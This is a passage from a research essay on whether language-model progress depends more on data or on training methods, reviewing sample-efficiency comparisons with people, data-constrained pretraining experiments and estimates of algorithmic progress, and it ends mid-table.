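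People also learn from speech tailored to them. Frank notes that adults simplify what they say to children and respond to what the children do. *Language and Experience* (2025) reports that both people and models learned video games faster when they had written advice as well as their own experience. Children also talk to themselves, and *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* treats the language learners produce as a neglected part of their input. Such practice can help a child use what she has heard, but it can't teach her a word she has never encountered. Even if counting self-talk doubled the best-read 20-year-old's total, Qwen3 would still have had 34,000 times as many words.

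Letting a model choose its own data may not help much unless it has a good way of choosing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) let models pick which goals to practise. In one experiment, GPT-5 repeated its previous goal 99% of the time. It was right 95% of the time while practising, but only 25% on a later test of similar goals and 5% on goals of a different kind.

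This supports part of each view. The method for choosing what to try is part of the learning program, so researchers may have to search for it. But an experiment also needs a response from something outside the learner, which in many jobs is a customer, a patient or a machine.

### A head start from evolution

People may need little data because evolution gave them a good inductive bias. Frank mentions that this bias could be innate knowledge of things like objects and other people, or a brain layout that leads people to acquire such knowledge quickly.

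The genome is too short to make up for the missing text bit for bit. Its 6 billion bits and a keen reader's 17 billion bits of language total 23 billion, and Qwen3's training text is still 50,000 times larger. But a bit of good inherited bias can help far more than a bit of text, as a hint about a password can help more than another copy of the hash. The bias must also be quite general, because people learn to read, program and drive, which their distant ancestors never did.

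An evolved bias is compatible with the search view, since a better learning program would contain good biases. But it does make the search look harder, because evolution drew on an enormous number of lives. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* lists a need for innate knowledge and a need for too much data as two objections that Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, raised in 2018. The two are closely linked, because a learner with more of the right knowledge built in needs less data.

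Observing people can prove that efficient learning is possible for something with a brain, a body and an upbringing, but it can't show which program does the learning or how much research it would take to find that program.

### Learning the same new games

Comparisons of lifetime totals involve learners that had different experiences and learned different things. Several recent tests instead give people and models the same unfamiliar task. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) found that two OpenAI models improved with practice on made-up grammars, and that the grammar that had been easier for people was also easier for the models. The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores AI systems by how many actions they need compared with people who are new to each game.

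*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and everyone had five attempts, or ten at the five hardest games. The models tested had fixed weights, so they could learn only from records of what had happened. A score of 100 matches a reference score, which for most games is the best possible.

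| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people had higher peak scores than any model. But they picked the best person separately for each game after seeing the scores, which favours people. The average student did far worse than the leading models and improved less.

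The comparison favours the models in other ways. They could write and run code, which the students could not, and the students may have tried less hard. In a game about predicting a machine's outputs, the two best players tested the machine dozens of times at first but had stopped testing it by the last attempt. Claude Opus 5 beat the average student's average score even without memory of earlier attempts, so some of the models' lead probably comes from what they knew or could work out before gaining experience of the game. Memory still mattered, since Claude Opus 5's scores fell from early to late attempts without it but rose by 11.4 points in an otherwise similar set-up where it could read full records of its earlier attempts.

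*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight openly available models on simple video games, and the people did better. Coloured squares stood for the objects, so players had to discover what each one did. People won 75% of the levels, and the models won between 11% and 65%. On levels they won, most of the models needed about as many steps as people to win for the first time, but people needed fewer steps to repeat a win, a median of 32 against 45 to 88 for the models. The conditions weren't quite equal, because the models had general hints about how such games work and the rules for moving to the next level differed.

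Botos and colleagues also trained neural networks on these games from scratch by reinforcement learning. These needed orders of magnitude more experience than either the people or the language models. The language models' advantage therefore probably comes largely from their earlier training, whose contents Botos and colleagues could not control.

These tests measure how well a trained model learns, which can be very different from how well its training algorithm learns. Gradient descent needed trillions of tokens to produce a model that can pick up a new game in five attempts. If such a model could learn a new job from similarly little experience, companies could get a sample-efficient worker without a sample-efficient training algorithm, because they could pay for the training data once and reuse the model. But each of these games lasts minutes and gives clear feedback, and a model can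 keep the whole record in its context window, whereas a new employee may learn for months from rare, ambiguous feedback.

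## Experiments that hold the data fixed and add computation

Researchers can train many models on the same corpus (a collection of text). If spending more computation on it produces better models, earlier training had not extracted all of its information. These experiments test the search view more directly than comparisons with people do, because nobody can raise the same child twice with two different learning programs.

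Most of these experiments measure a model's loss on new text from the same source as the training data. They usually calculate it with natural logarithms, so one unit equals 1.44 bits. A loss of $L$ means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among $e^L$ equally likely tokens. Losses from different studies aren't comparable, because the studies use different test text and divide it into tokens differently.

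### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to use more computation on a corpus is to train on it more than once. Each pass is called an epoch, and most early large language models trained for only one. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained over 400 models to measure how much additional epochs help. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion weights trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

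They summarised their results in a formula for the amount of fresh data that would be as useful as the repeated data:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of epochs after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a constant of about 15. Under this formula, four epochs are equivalent to one epoch on 3.7 times as much unique data, and sixteen epochs are equivalent to one epoch on 10.5 times as much. This multiplier never exceeds 16, however many epochs are run.

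Even that ceiling is too high, because the formula can't represent a model that gets worse with more training. Models eventually overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that don't help with new text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated training directly with single epochs on the same text and on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as a fresh one. With up to 20 training tokens per weight, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs. With 300 tokens per weight, that took about ten epochs. In about a quarter of the comparisons, repetition produced a worse model than a single epoch on the same text did.

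For a corpus of 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong predict that the best model has 164 million weights and trains for 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, any further computation makes the result worse, whether through a larger model or more epochs. They kept the training recipe fixed throughout, so this doesn't show that data would be the limit with a different recipe.

### Changing the recipe

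In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) also varied the training recipe. They fixed a corpus of 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the best model they could train on it with unlimited computation. With the standard recipe, their best loss was 3.75. Training for too many epochs raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

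Their first change was to strengthen weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight then stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, which makes it harder for the model to memorise details. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models was over 30 times higher. With this setting tuned, larger models did better at all four sizes tested. The losses fitted the curve

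$$L = 3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. Doubling the size of the model roughly halves the last term, which is about 0.035 for a model with 1.4 billion weights. However large the model, the curve never falls below 3.43, so Kim and colleagues take that as the loss this recipe would reach with infinite computation. A curve with three adjustable constants will fit four points fairly easily, so the good fit is weak evidence. However, the estimated limit varied by at most 0.02 when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

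The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which is called ensembling. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each beat the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that several patterns in the text can each help predict the same token. A single model tends to learn one of them, while separately trained models may learn different ones.

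| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Equally likely tokens | Data the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best result | 3.75 | 43 | 200 million |
| Strong weight decay, limit for ever larger models | 3.43 | 31 | 2.29 times as much |
| Limit for ever more models of 300 million weights | 3.27 | 26 | not given |
| Limit for ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 | 24 | 5.17 times as much |

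Kim and colleagues extrapolated repeatedly to get the 5.17 figure, fitting a curve to the results for each model size and then another curve to the limits of those curves. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much data.

Each new method beat the loss that had seemed the best possible even with infinite computation. These limits therefore apply to particular training methods, and a better method might learn still more from the same text. That supports the search view, but more data also helped every method. According to the fitted curves, ten times as much text would lower the last limit from 3.17 to about 2.65, almost as large a drop as all the changes of method achieved together.

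Running many models for every prediction takes a lot of computation, so Kim and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a new model is trained on the output of others. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million weights, and trained a single model of that size on this text mixed with the original corpus. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble had 3.32 and the distilled model had 3.36, so the distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

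A single model could even teach a better one of the same size. Zenil and colleagues argue that a perfect student only copies its teacher, but this result is consistent with their argument because the student also trained on the original text. The teachers had trained only on the same 200 million tokens, so the extra computation must have made information already in the corpus easier to learn.

Kim and colleagues report a larger factor, 17.5, for mathematics. They continued training one of Meta's Llama models on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. But the single model used another group's settings, and reducing the batch size (the amount of text processed in each training step) had alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The Llama model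 had also been trained on a far larger corpus beforehand, so this result is weak evidence about learning from scratch.

### A contest with 100 million tokens

In February 2026, the research group Q Labs turned this kind of experiment into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Contestants all train on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss wins. In the unlimited track, they may use about 100,000 times as much computation as a simple model needs for one pass through the data.

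| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with 2.7 billion weights and strong weight decay | 3.402 |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 |
| 4 March | Better network design | 3.185 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before it | 3.126 |
| 19 March | Larger models that run some layers repeatedly | 3.045 |
| 31 March | 20 models, with a better way of averaging them | 3.024 |
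| 23 April | More models, with further changes to design and training | 3.001 |

In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues reached 2.987 in *q0* (2026) by collecting many models from each training run. Every two epochs, they saved a copy of the model, then temporarily increased the size of the training steps to push the model towards a different solution. Five runs produced 480 models over 960 epochs in total. After a warm-up, each model also learned to match the previous one's predictions. Mandal and colleagues then used a small amount of separate text to choose the weight given to each model's predictions. A smaller version of this method needed about 56 epochs to match eight separately trained models that took 256 epochs in total.

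Mandal and colleagues estimate that a standard model would need 12.9 times as much data to reach a loss of 2.987. This figure isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because Kim and colleagues' baseline already included repeated data. In Mandal and colleagues' tests, ordinary training gave a loss of 3.802 after one epoch and 3.365 after four. Repeating the data alone therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement from 3.802 to 2.987.

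The effect on the models' abilities is harder to see. On three tests of simple science and everyday reasoning, average accuracy rose from 64.4% for the eight separate models to 66.0% for the 480. The margin of error on each test was about one percentage point.

Another track of the contest, which limits each training run to one hour on a single machine with eight processors, helps to separate the two levels of search. Its best loss fell from 3.402 to 3.195 between 26 February and 26 April, about half the improvement in the unlimited track over nearly the same period. The data stayed the same and the running time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes, so most of this gain came from people's search for a better learning algorithm. The unlimited track also benefited from much longer training.

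Contestants select changes by their loss on a fixed set of test text, so some of the progress could come from fitting that particular text. This fitting is unlikely to explain much of the progress. Picking the best of 1,000 ideas at each of ten steps would give them only about 100 bits of information about a test set of 10 million tokens.

The April record cost around $4,000 in computing time, at the price Q Labs gives for its first baseline. Anyone can download a billion tokens of web text for almost nothing, so these methods make economic sense only when more text of the right kind is unavailable.

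### Filling in hidden words

Most language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in tokens hidden at random. The training program hides different tokens in each epoch, so the same sentence gives the model a new prediction task each time. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion models learn more from repeated text than left-to-right models do, and overtake them once they have enough computation.

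Later that year, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) argued that the advantage came mainly from hiding tokens at random. Left-to-right models did as well or better when they trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, then compared the two kinds of model under weak and strong weight decay. These are the losses for models with 257 million weights, trained on 100 million tokens:

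| Model | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion clearly beat the baseline at the usual weight decay. With strong weight decay, the difference nearly vanished. The baseline's loss was slightly lower, but this doesn't show that diffusion was worse, because the figure for diffusion is only an upper bound on its loss. Poor tuning of the baseline had greatly exaggerated diffusion's advantage, and it could inflate any claim that a method needs several times less data.

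Hiding tokens still helped when combined with strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained left-to-right models on both the normal text and a version with some tokens hidden. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much data, for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens. The score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, also rose from 45% to 55%, which is only five percentage points better than guessing.

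### Corpora the size of a childhood

BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, compares ways of learning from roughly as many words as a child might hear. Its two standard tracks allow up to 10 million and 100 million words, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). The organisers want to make training more efficient and to learn about how humans learn language.

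GPT-BERT won in 2024. It was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones, an approach similar to Xu and colleagues' later method. The organisers found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher, which suggests that the others could have learned more from even these small corpora. They also reported that the best entries in the first year outscored some models trained on trillions of words.

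The winners weren't necessarily as capable as those larger models, because the contest tests a narrow set of language skills. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the standard tracks concentrate on specific tests of sentence structure. A model can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to hold a conversation or explain what the sentence implies. The gap between models and people can also remain wide, since the models trained on child-sized collections failed at questions two-year-olds can answer.

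BabyLM has also had a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. A good result in this track shows that the small model can learn from a good teacher, but not that the small corpus was enough, because the teacher may have learned from far more text.

### Rewriting a corpus

The same problem affects experiments that use a model to rephrase or expand a corpus. Suppose the model rewrites "born in Lyon" as "born in Lyon, in France". If it learned from other text that Lyon is in France, it has added data as well as computation.

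In a 2024 experiment, Pratyush Maini and colleagues used a model from the company Mistral to rephrase web pages. Training on the rephrased pages together with the originals was about three times faster. But the Mistral model had already been trained on a large outside corpus, so the result can't show how much of the gain came from the original pages. Xu and colleagues report that another team more recently found that the loss on ordinary web text kept falling as they produced more rephrased versions of documents.

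A cleaner experiment would use a helper model trained only on the corpus it rewrites. Kim and colleagues' distillation meets that condition, although their teacher models wrote new text instead of rephrasing particular documents. A helper trained on 200 million tokens may be too weak to follow an instruction such as "explain this more clearly". The helpers that rewrite text best are therefore often the least suitable for testing how much a small corpus contains.

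### From millions of tokens to trillions

Most of these experiments used between 100 million and 2 billion different tokens, whereas Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and found savings of over five times at every size. They expect the savings to persist with larger corpora because the curves for the different methods have similar shapes. But Qwen3's corpus is more than 20,000 times the size of their largest, and their tests covered only an eightfold range.

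Some results change with model size. When Chai and Xiong kept the corpus at a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they enlarged the corpus in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. A small experiment may therefore be a good guide to a large one if the ratio of data to weights is the same, and a poor one otherwise.

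Xu and colleagues found that a lack of data hurts larger models more than smaller ones. The Chinchilla formula can't describe this, because its separate terms for size and data imply that extra data helps every model equally. When the formula was fitted to corpora of up to 300 million tokens, its predictions of the losses at 400 million were off by 0.025 on average. A formula in which size and data interact was off by 0.005. The Chinchilla formula's estimate of how much a larger model can make up for having less data is therefore unreliable when models go through a small corpus many times.

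The savings found so far are also small compared with the gap between models and people. Even if the factor of 12.9 applied to Qwen3, researchers would need more than four successive improvements of that size to cut its training text to the amount a well-read 20-year-old has taken in. Like the Occam bound, the experiments cover only new text from the same source, so they don't address Reed's concern about jobs missing from the data.

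The largest models also have far fewer weights per token of training text than the models in these experiments. Mandal and colleagues used 18 weights for every token. At that ratio, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would need a model with about 650 trillion weights, 130 times Patel's estimate for today's leading models. Going through the text 960 times would then take roughly 125,000 times the computation of a single epoch with a model of today's size. Kim and colleagues' best single model, which saved about half the data, used seven weights per token and eight epochs. The same approach on Qwen3's corpus would still take about 400 times the computation of that single epoch. Unless the same savings require far less computation on large corpora, AI companies can't yet afford to learn as much from their existing text as these experiments suggest is possible.

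## Whether past progress came from better data or better training methods

Between 2019 and 2025, developers of language models changed their data, training methods and amount of computation together, so comparing an old model with a new one can't show which change made the difference. Researchers have tried to separate the causes by retraining old and new versions under controlled conditions, fitting formulas to the published results of many models, and examining how famous breakthroughs came about.

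### Old recipes with new data

In September 2026, Patel and a co-author published an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe (a network design and the settings for training it) and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from the one for OpenAI's GPT-2 to the one for OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far wider crawl of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

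Patel and his co-author trained small models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, using $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing losses would have been unfair, because a model tends to have a lower loss on text that resembles its training data.

They expressed each improvement as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the training computation needed for the same performance. To find the multiplier for the 2025 corpus, you take the score that models reach on the 2019 corpus with $10^{19}$ operations, then look for the smallest amount of computation that reaches the same score on the 2025 corpus. If that is $8.3\times10^{17}$ operations, the multiplier is

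$$\frac{10^{19}}{8.3\times10^{17}}\approx 12$$

That was the result for data. The multiplier for better recipes over the same six years was 3.7.

Replacing both the recipe and the corpus produced a gain that averaged 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is much less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 for the corpus and 3.7 for the recipe. Taken at face value, the 2025 recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25 for someone who already has the 2025 corpus.

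The effects of recipe and corpus on test scores, by contrast, are nearly additive. Patel and his co-author tried all 49 pairings of recipe and corpus at $3.16\times10^{18}$ operations, and a sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. Both findings can hold, because a saving in computation depends on how steeply scores rise with computation as well as on the lead in score. If the best pairing's scores rise steeply, a small cut in computation can erase a large lead, so the saving may be modest.

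Patel and his co-author doubt that their result applies to the largest models. Their biggest runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation that Google used for PaLM in 2022. Poor text takes up capacity that a small network needs, while a large network has room for almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run would have to repeat the same text dozens of times.

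But data could also matter more in larger runs. A run of $10^{19}$ operations needs only about 6 billion tokens if it follows the Chinchilla proportions, so even the 9 billion in OpenWebText were enough. The experiment therefore tested the effect of data quality but barely tested the effect of quantity. At $10^{23}$ operations, a model would have to go through OpenWebText more than 60 times, so the newer corpora would also benefit from being larger.

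The 3.7 figure probably understates what research on recipes achieved. Patel and his co-author think its main contribution was to make larger runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory as networks grew. Small runs rarely fail in these ways, so they don't show this benefit.

The choice of tests matters too. The Pile, a corpus of 22 sources including patents, court opinions and program code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The tests consist mostly of questions in ordinary English prose, and Patel and his co-author suspect that little of what a model learns from patents or code helps it answer them. The corpora might have ranked differently on programming tests.

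Some evidence suggests that data quality still matters at a thousand times this scale. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) kept the training recipe fixed and trained models with 7 billion weights on 280 billion tokens each. The models got between 35% and 44% of questions right on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, depending on the details of the program that filtered the text. With 2.6 trillion tokens of their best data, a model of this size reached 64%. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computation. Diminishing returns explain part of that extra computation, since Meta trained a network of similar size on nearly six times as much text.

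### Design changes that pay off at scale

In a complementary experiment, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) kept the training data fixed and changed the method. They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one part at a time with an alternative.

| Part | Change | Compute multiplier |
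|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding, which tells the network the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | Moved from after each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the exact version of gradient descent | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
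| Schedule for changing the size of the training steps | Any of three common ones | Less than 1.05 |

These gains also overlap. Restoring older versions of four parts together should have undone a 3.55-fold gain, but it undid only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in the Model T, so anyone judging from that test would overrate the modern engine.

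Much larger gains came from the transformer itself. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. For very weak models, replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer cut the computation by a factor of 7.9. With more computation the advantage grew, and the losses fitted these curves:

$$L_{\text{transformer}}=1.9+\frac{86.2}{C^{0.093}}\qquad L_{\text{LSTM}}=1.9+\frac{39.7}{C^{0.067}}$$

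$C$ is the number of training operations, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that they assume no model can remove. The exponent is larger for the transformer, so its loss falls faster as $C$ grows. On these curves, every tenfold increase in the transformer's training operations multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

The other gain that depends on scale came from the Chinchilla formula, which corrected an earlier one that OpenAI published in 2020. Developers who followed the earlier formula put too much of their computation into larger networks and too little into longer training on more text. The error hardly mattered for small models but wasted a lot of computation on large ones. The correction is hard to assign to either view, because the better training method that researchers discovered was to use more data.

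Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the computation that notable models used in 2023 and get a total multiplier of 3,360 over an LSTM. The move to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6. Because these factors multiply, they can be compared fairly by counting doublings. The total is 11.7 doublings, and the two changes that depend on scale, transformers and the Chinchilla correction, account for 10.4 of them, or 88%.

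The share is more reliable than the total. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the total was 6,930 and the share was 89%. The LSTM runs stopped below $10^{17}$ operations, so the estimate extends the curves by about five powers of ten. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still have to match the measurements at $10^{16}$ operations. Researchers have studied the scaling of LSTMs less thoroughly than that of transformers, so better settings for the LSTM might also shrink the gap.

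If the pattern is right, the search for better methods has produced one great success, one valuable correction and many small improvements. The search would also take more computing power than you would expect from the number of ideas, because researchers who test a design only on small models may discard it before its advantage appears. More recently, the innovations that most helped the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model were ones that work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

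### What a prediction score can miss

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on the choice of data, and their way of scoring models would have hidden much of its effect. They trained and tested every model on C4, a public collection of web text. If a developer replaces half of the web pages in a training set with textbooks, the model will probably answer exam questions better, but it may get worse at predicting the next word of a product review or a cookie notice, and so score worse on web text. When the test text comes from the same collection as the training text, that collection is already close to ideal training data, so no filter can improve on it much.

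Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate from other research that better data gave a multiplier of up to 3, but consider it too uncertain to include in their total. They mention that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in the tests by Li and colleagues.

Patel's experiment, by contrast, used scoring that favours better data, because developers of recent corpora have preferred pages that help with general knowledge and reasoning, which is much of what its ten tests measure. Each experiment therefore scored models in a way that favoured the factor it found most important, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Better methods did most to improve the prediction of ordinary text, and better data did most to improve answers to exam questions, at least in small models.

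### Estimates from published results

Statistical studies cover many more models but can't vary one cause at a time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which progress depends on the date:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

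$N$ is again the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ a reference year. The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how quickly developers learned to do more with the same size of network and the same amount of text.

On the best fit, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so it fell roughly threefold a year. The original 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months. After an update to the data, the interval for the yearly reduction widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

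Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold reduction in the computation needed for the same performance, though no model in the dataset shows a reduction half as large. Over the same period, the computation used for training grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to this growth in scale. Of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, they attribute 49% to larger networks, 32% to more text, 17% to more efficient use of each token and 2% to more efficient use of each weight.

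The 32% for more text is evidence that the quantity of data mattered, but the 17% could support either view. If a later model reaches the same loss with half as much text, the formula counts that as progress in the use of data, whether the developers had cleaner text or a better learning algorithm. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these two causes. They also told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that their approach doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

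Image recognition is a cleaner case, because researchers trained on the same labelled photographs, ImageNet, for years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained well-known networks from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 winner fell 44-fold. Better methods, without better data, therefore reduced it about 1.7-fold a year, faster than the 1.24-fold a year that Patel and his co-author found for language-model recipes.

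Anson Ho, the first author of the study of language models, reconsidered its meaning in an article for the research organisation Epoch AI in February 2026. Forecasters usually measure "algorithmic progress" as the improvement left after accounting for computation, so the term also covers better data. Ho now thinks the name is probably wrong. His best guess is that the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. At that rate, it would have fallen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the designs of the two models do not differ enough to make that plausible.

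Better data could explain some of the difference, especially text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of learning from another model's output, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation, though that figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Ho also notes that models kept improving in the year before his article although training computation grew little. He thinks data explains this better than designs that need scale, but he is not convinced that the two together account for the whole trend.

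More fundamentally, all such estimates treat every developer as equally skilled at any given date, so they can mistake the advantages of a well-run laboratory for progress over time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher on AI progress, has argued that after correcting for this, the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated.

At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the method. A commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous computation to make up for inefficient training, which would make almost any successor look like a breakthrough.

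### Millidge's claim and Byrnes's accounting

Millidge made his case for data in August 2025, before Gundlach and colleagues or Patel and his co-author published their experiments. He wrote that Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet performs vastly better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to the data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge numbers of artificial questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. He compares the models to two children of equal talent, one of whom has spent years preparing for a particular exam. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

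He also cites AI companies' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion. This shows that developers value such data, but not how much the data improved their models. Millidge says his argument is based on experience, not detailed evidence. Patel's experiment later supported his argument for small models and filtered web text, but did not test the expert answers and artificial exercises that Millidge emphasised most.

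Byrnes reached a similar view of methods through a different argument. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, he objected to how people cite two well-known rates of progress, one of which is the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues. In a hypothetical case, everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of computation. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than it was in 2018, a measurement against LSTMs will show tenfold progress over those seven years, even though nobody improved the algorithm after 2018.

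A commenter doubted that Ho and colleagues had made this mistake, because their data included models from different dates that used similar amounts of computation. If the later models were no better than the earlier ones, the formula should show no progress. That is right in principle, but computation increased so closely with date in their data that it's hard to separate the effects of the two.

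The other rate comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that improvements in methods and efficiency produced roughly a fourfold gain each year. Byrnes suspects this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and delays in moving data between them reduce the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If engineers restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods. An outsider who multiplied that by the number of new chips would overestimate the company's progress, because the chips are only working as well as the old ones did. Amodei was guessing at the current rate, so his figure may not apply to earlier years.

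Byrnes's own estimate is that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Patel's experiment later gave 24% a year for recipes. Byrnes checked his estimate against nanochat, a small model that Karpathy published with its training code. It matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes splits the saving of roughly 600-fold like this:

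$$600\approx \underbrace{6}_{\text{cheaper hardware}}\times\underbrace{5}_{\text{learning algorithm}}\times\underbrace{2.5}_{\text{efficient code}}\times\underbrace{8}_{\text{better data}}$$

Only the total is based on known costs. He chose the factor of 8 for data because it seemed plausible and made the product match that total, so it is a consistency check, not a measurement.

Even a specific example can be hard to attribute to data or training methods. One commenter pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth of the computation of two public models from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of everyday reasoning. Nothing in the published description of Gopher's algorithm obviously explains this. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training set held about 20 times as many books. Unpublished skill in training would explain the result equally well, and nobody outside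 DeepMind can run the experiment that would decide between the two explanations.

Byrnes sees the history of language models as weak evidence that researchers soon get close to the best possible use of their data and hardware, unless someone finds a fundamentally different approach. If so, data usually limits progress, but rare, large advances depend on the search for a new approach. He expects such an advance to produce AI that relies much less on training data, so he need not expect data to remain the usual limit.

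### Histories of famous breakthroughs

Wissner-Gross compared six breakthroughs with the dates of the algorithm and the dataset behind each one. These are the ages, in years, that he gives in Edge:

| Breakthrough | Algorithm | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of natural speech, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's win at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
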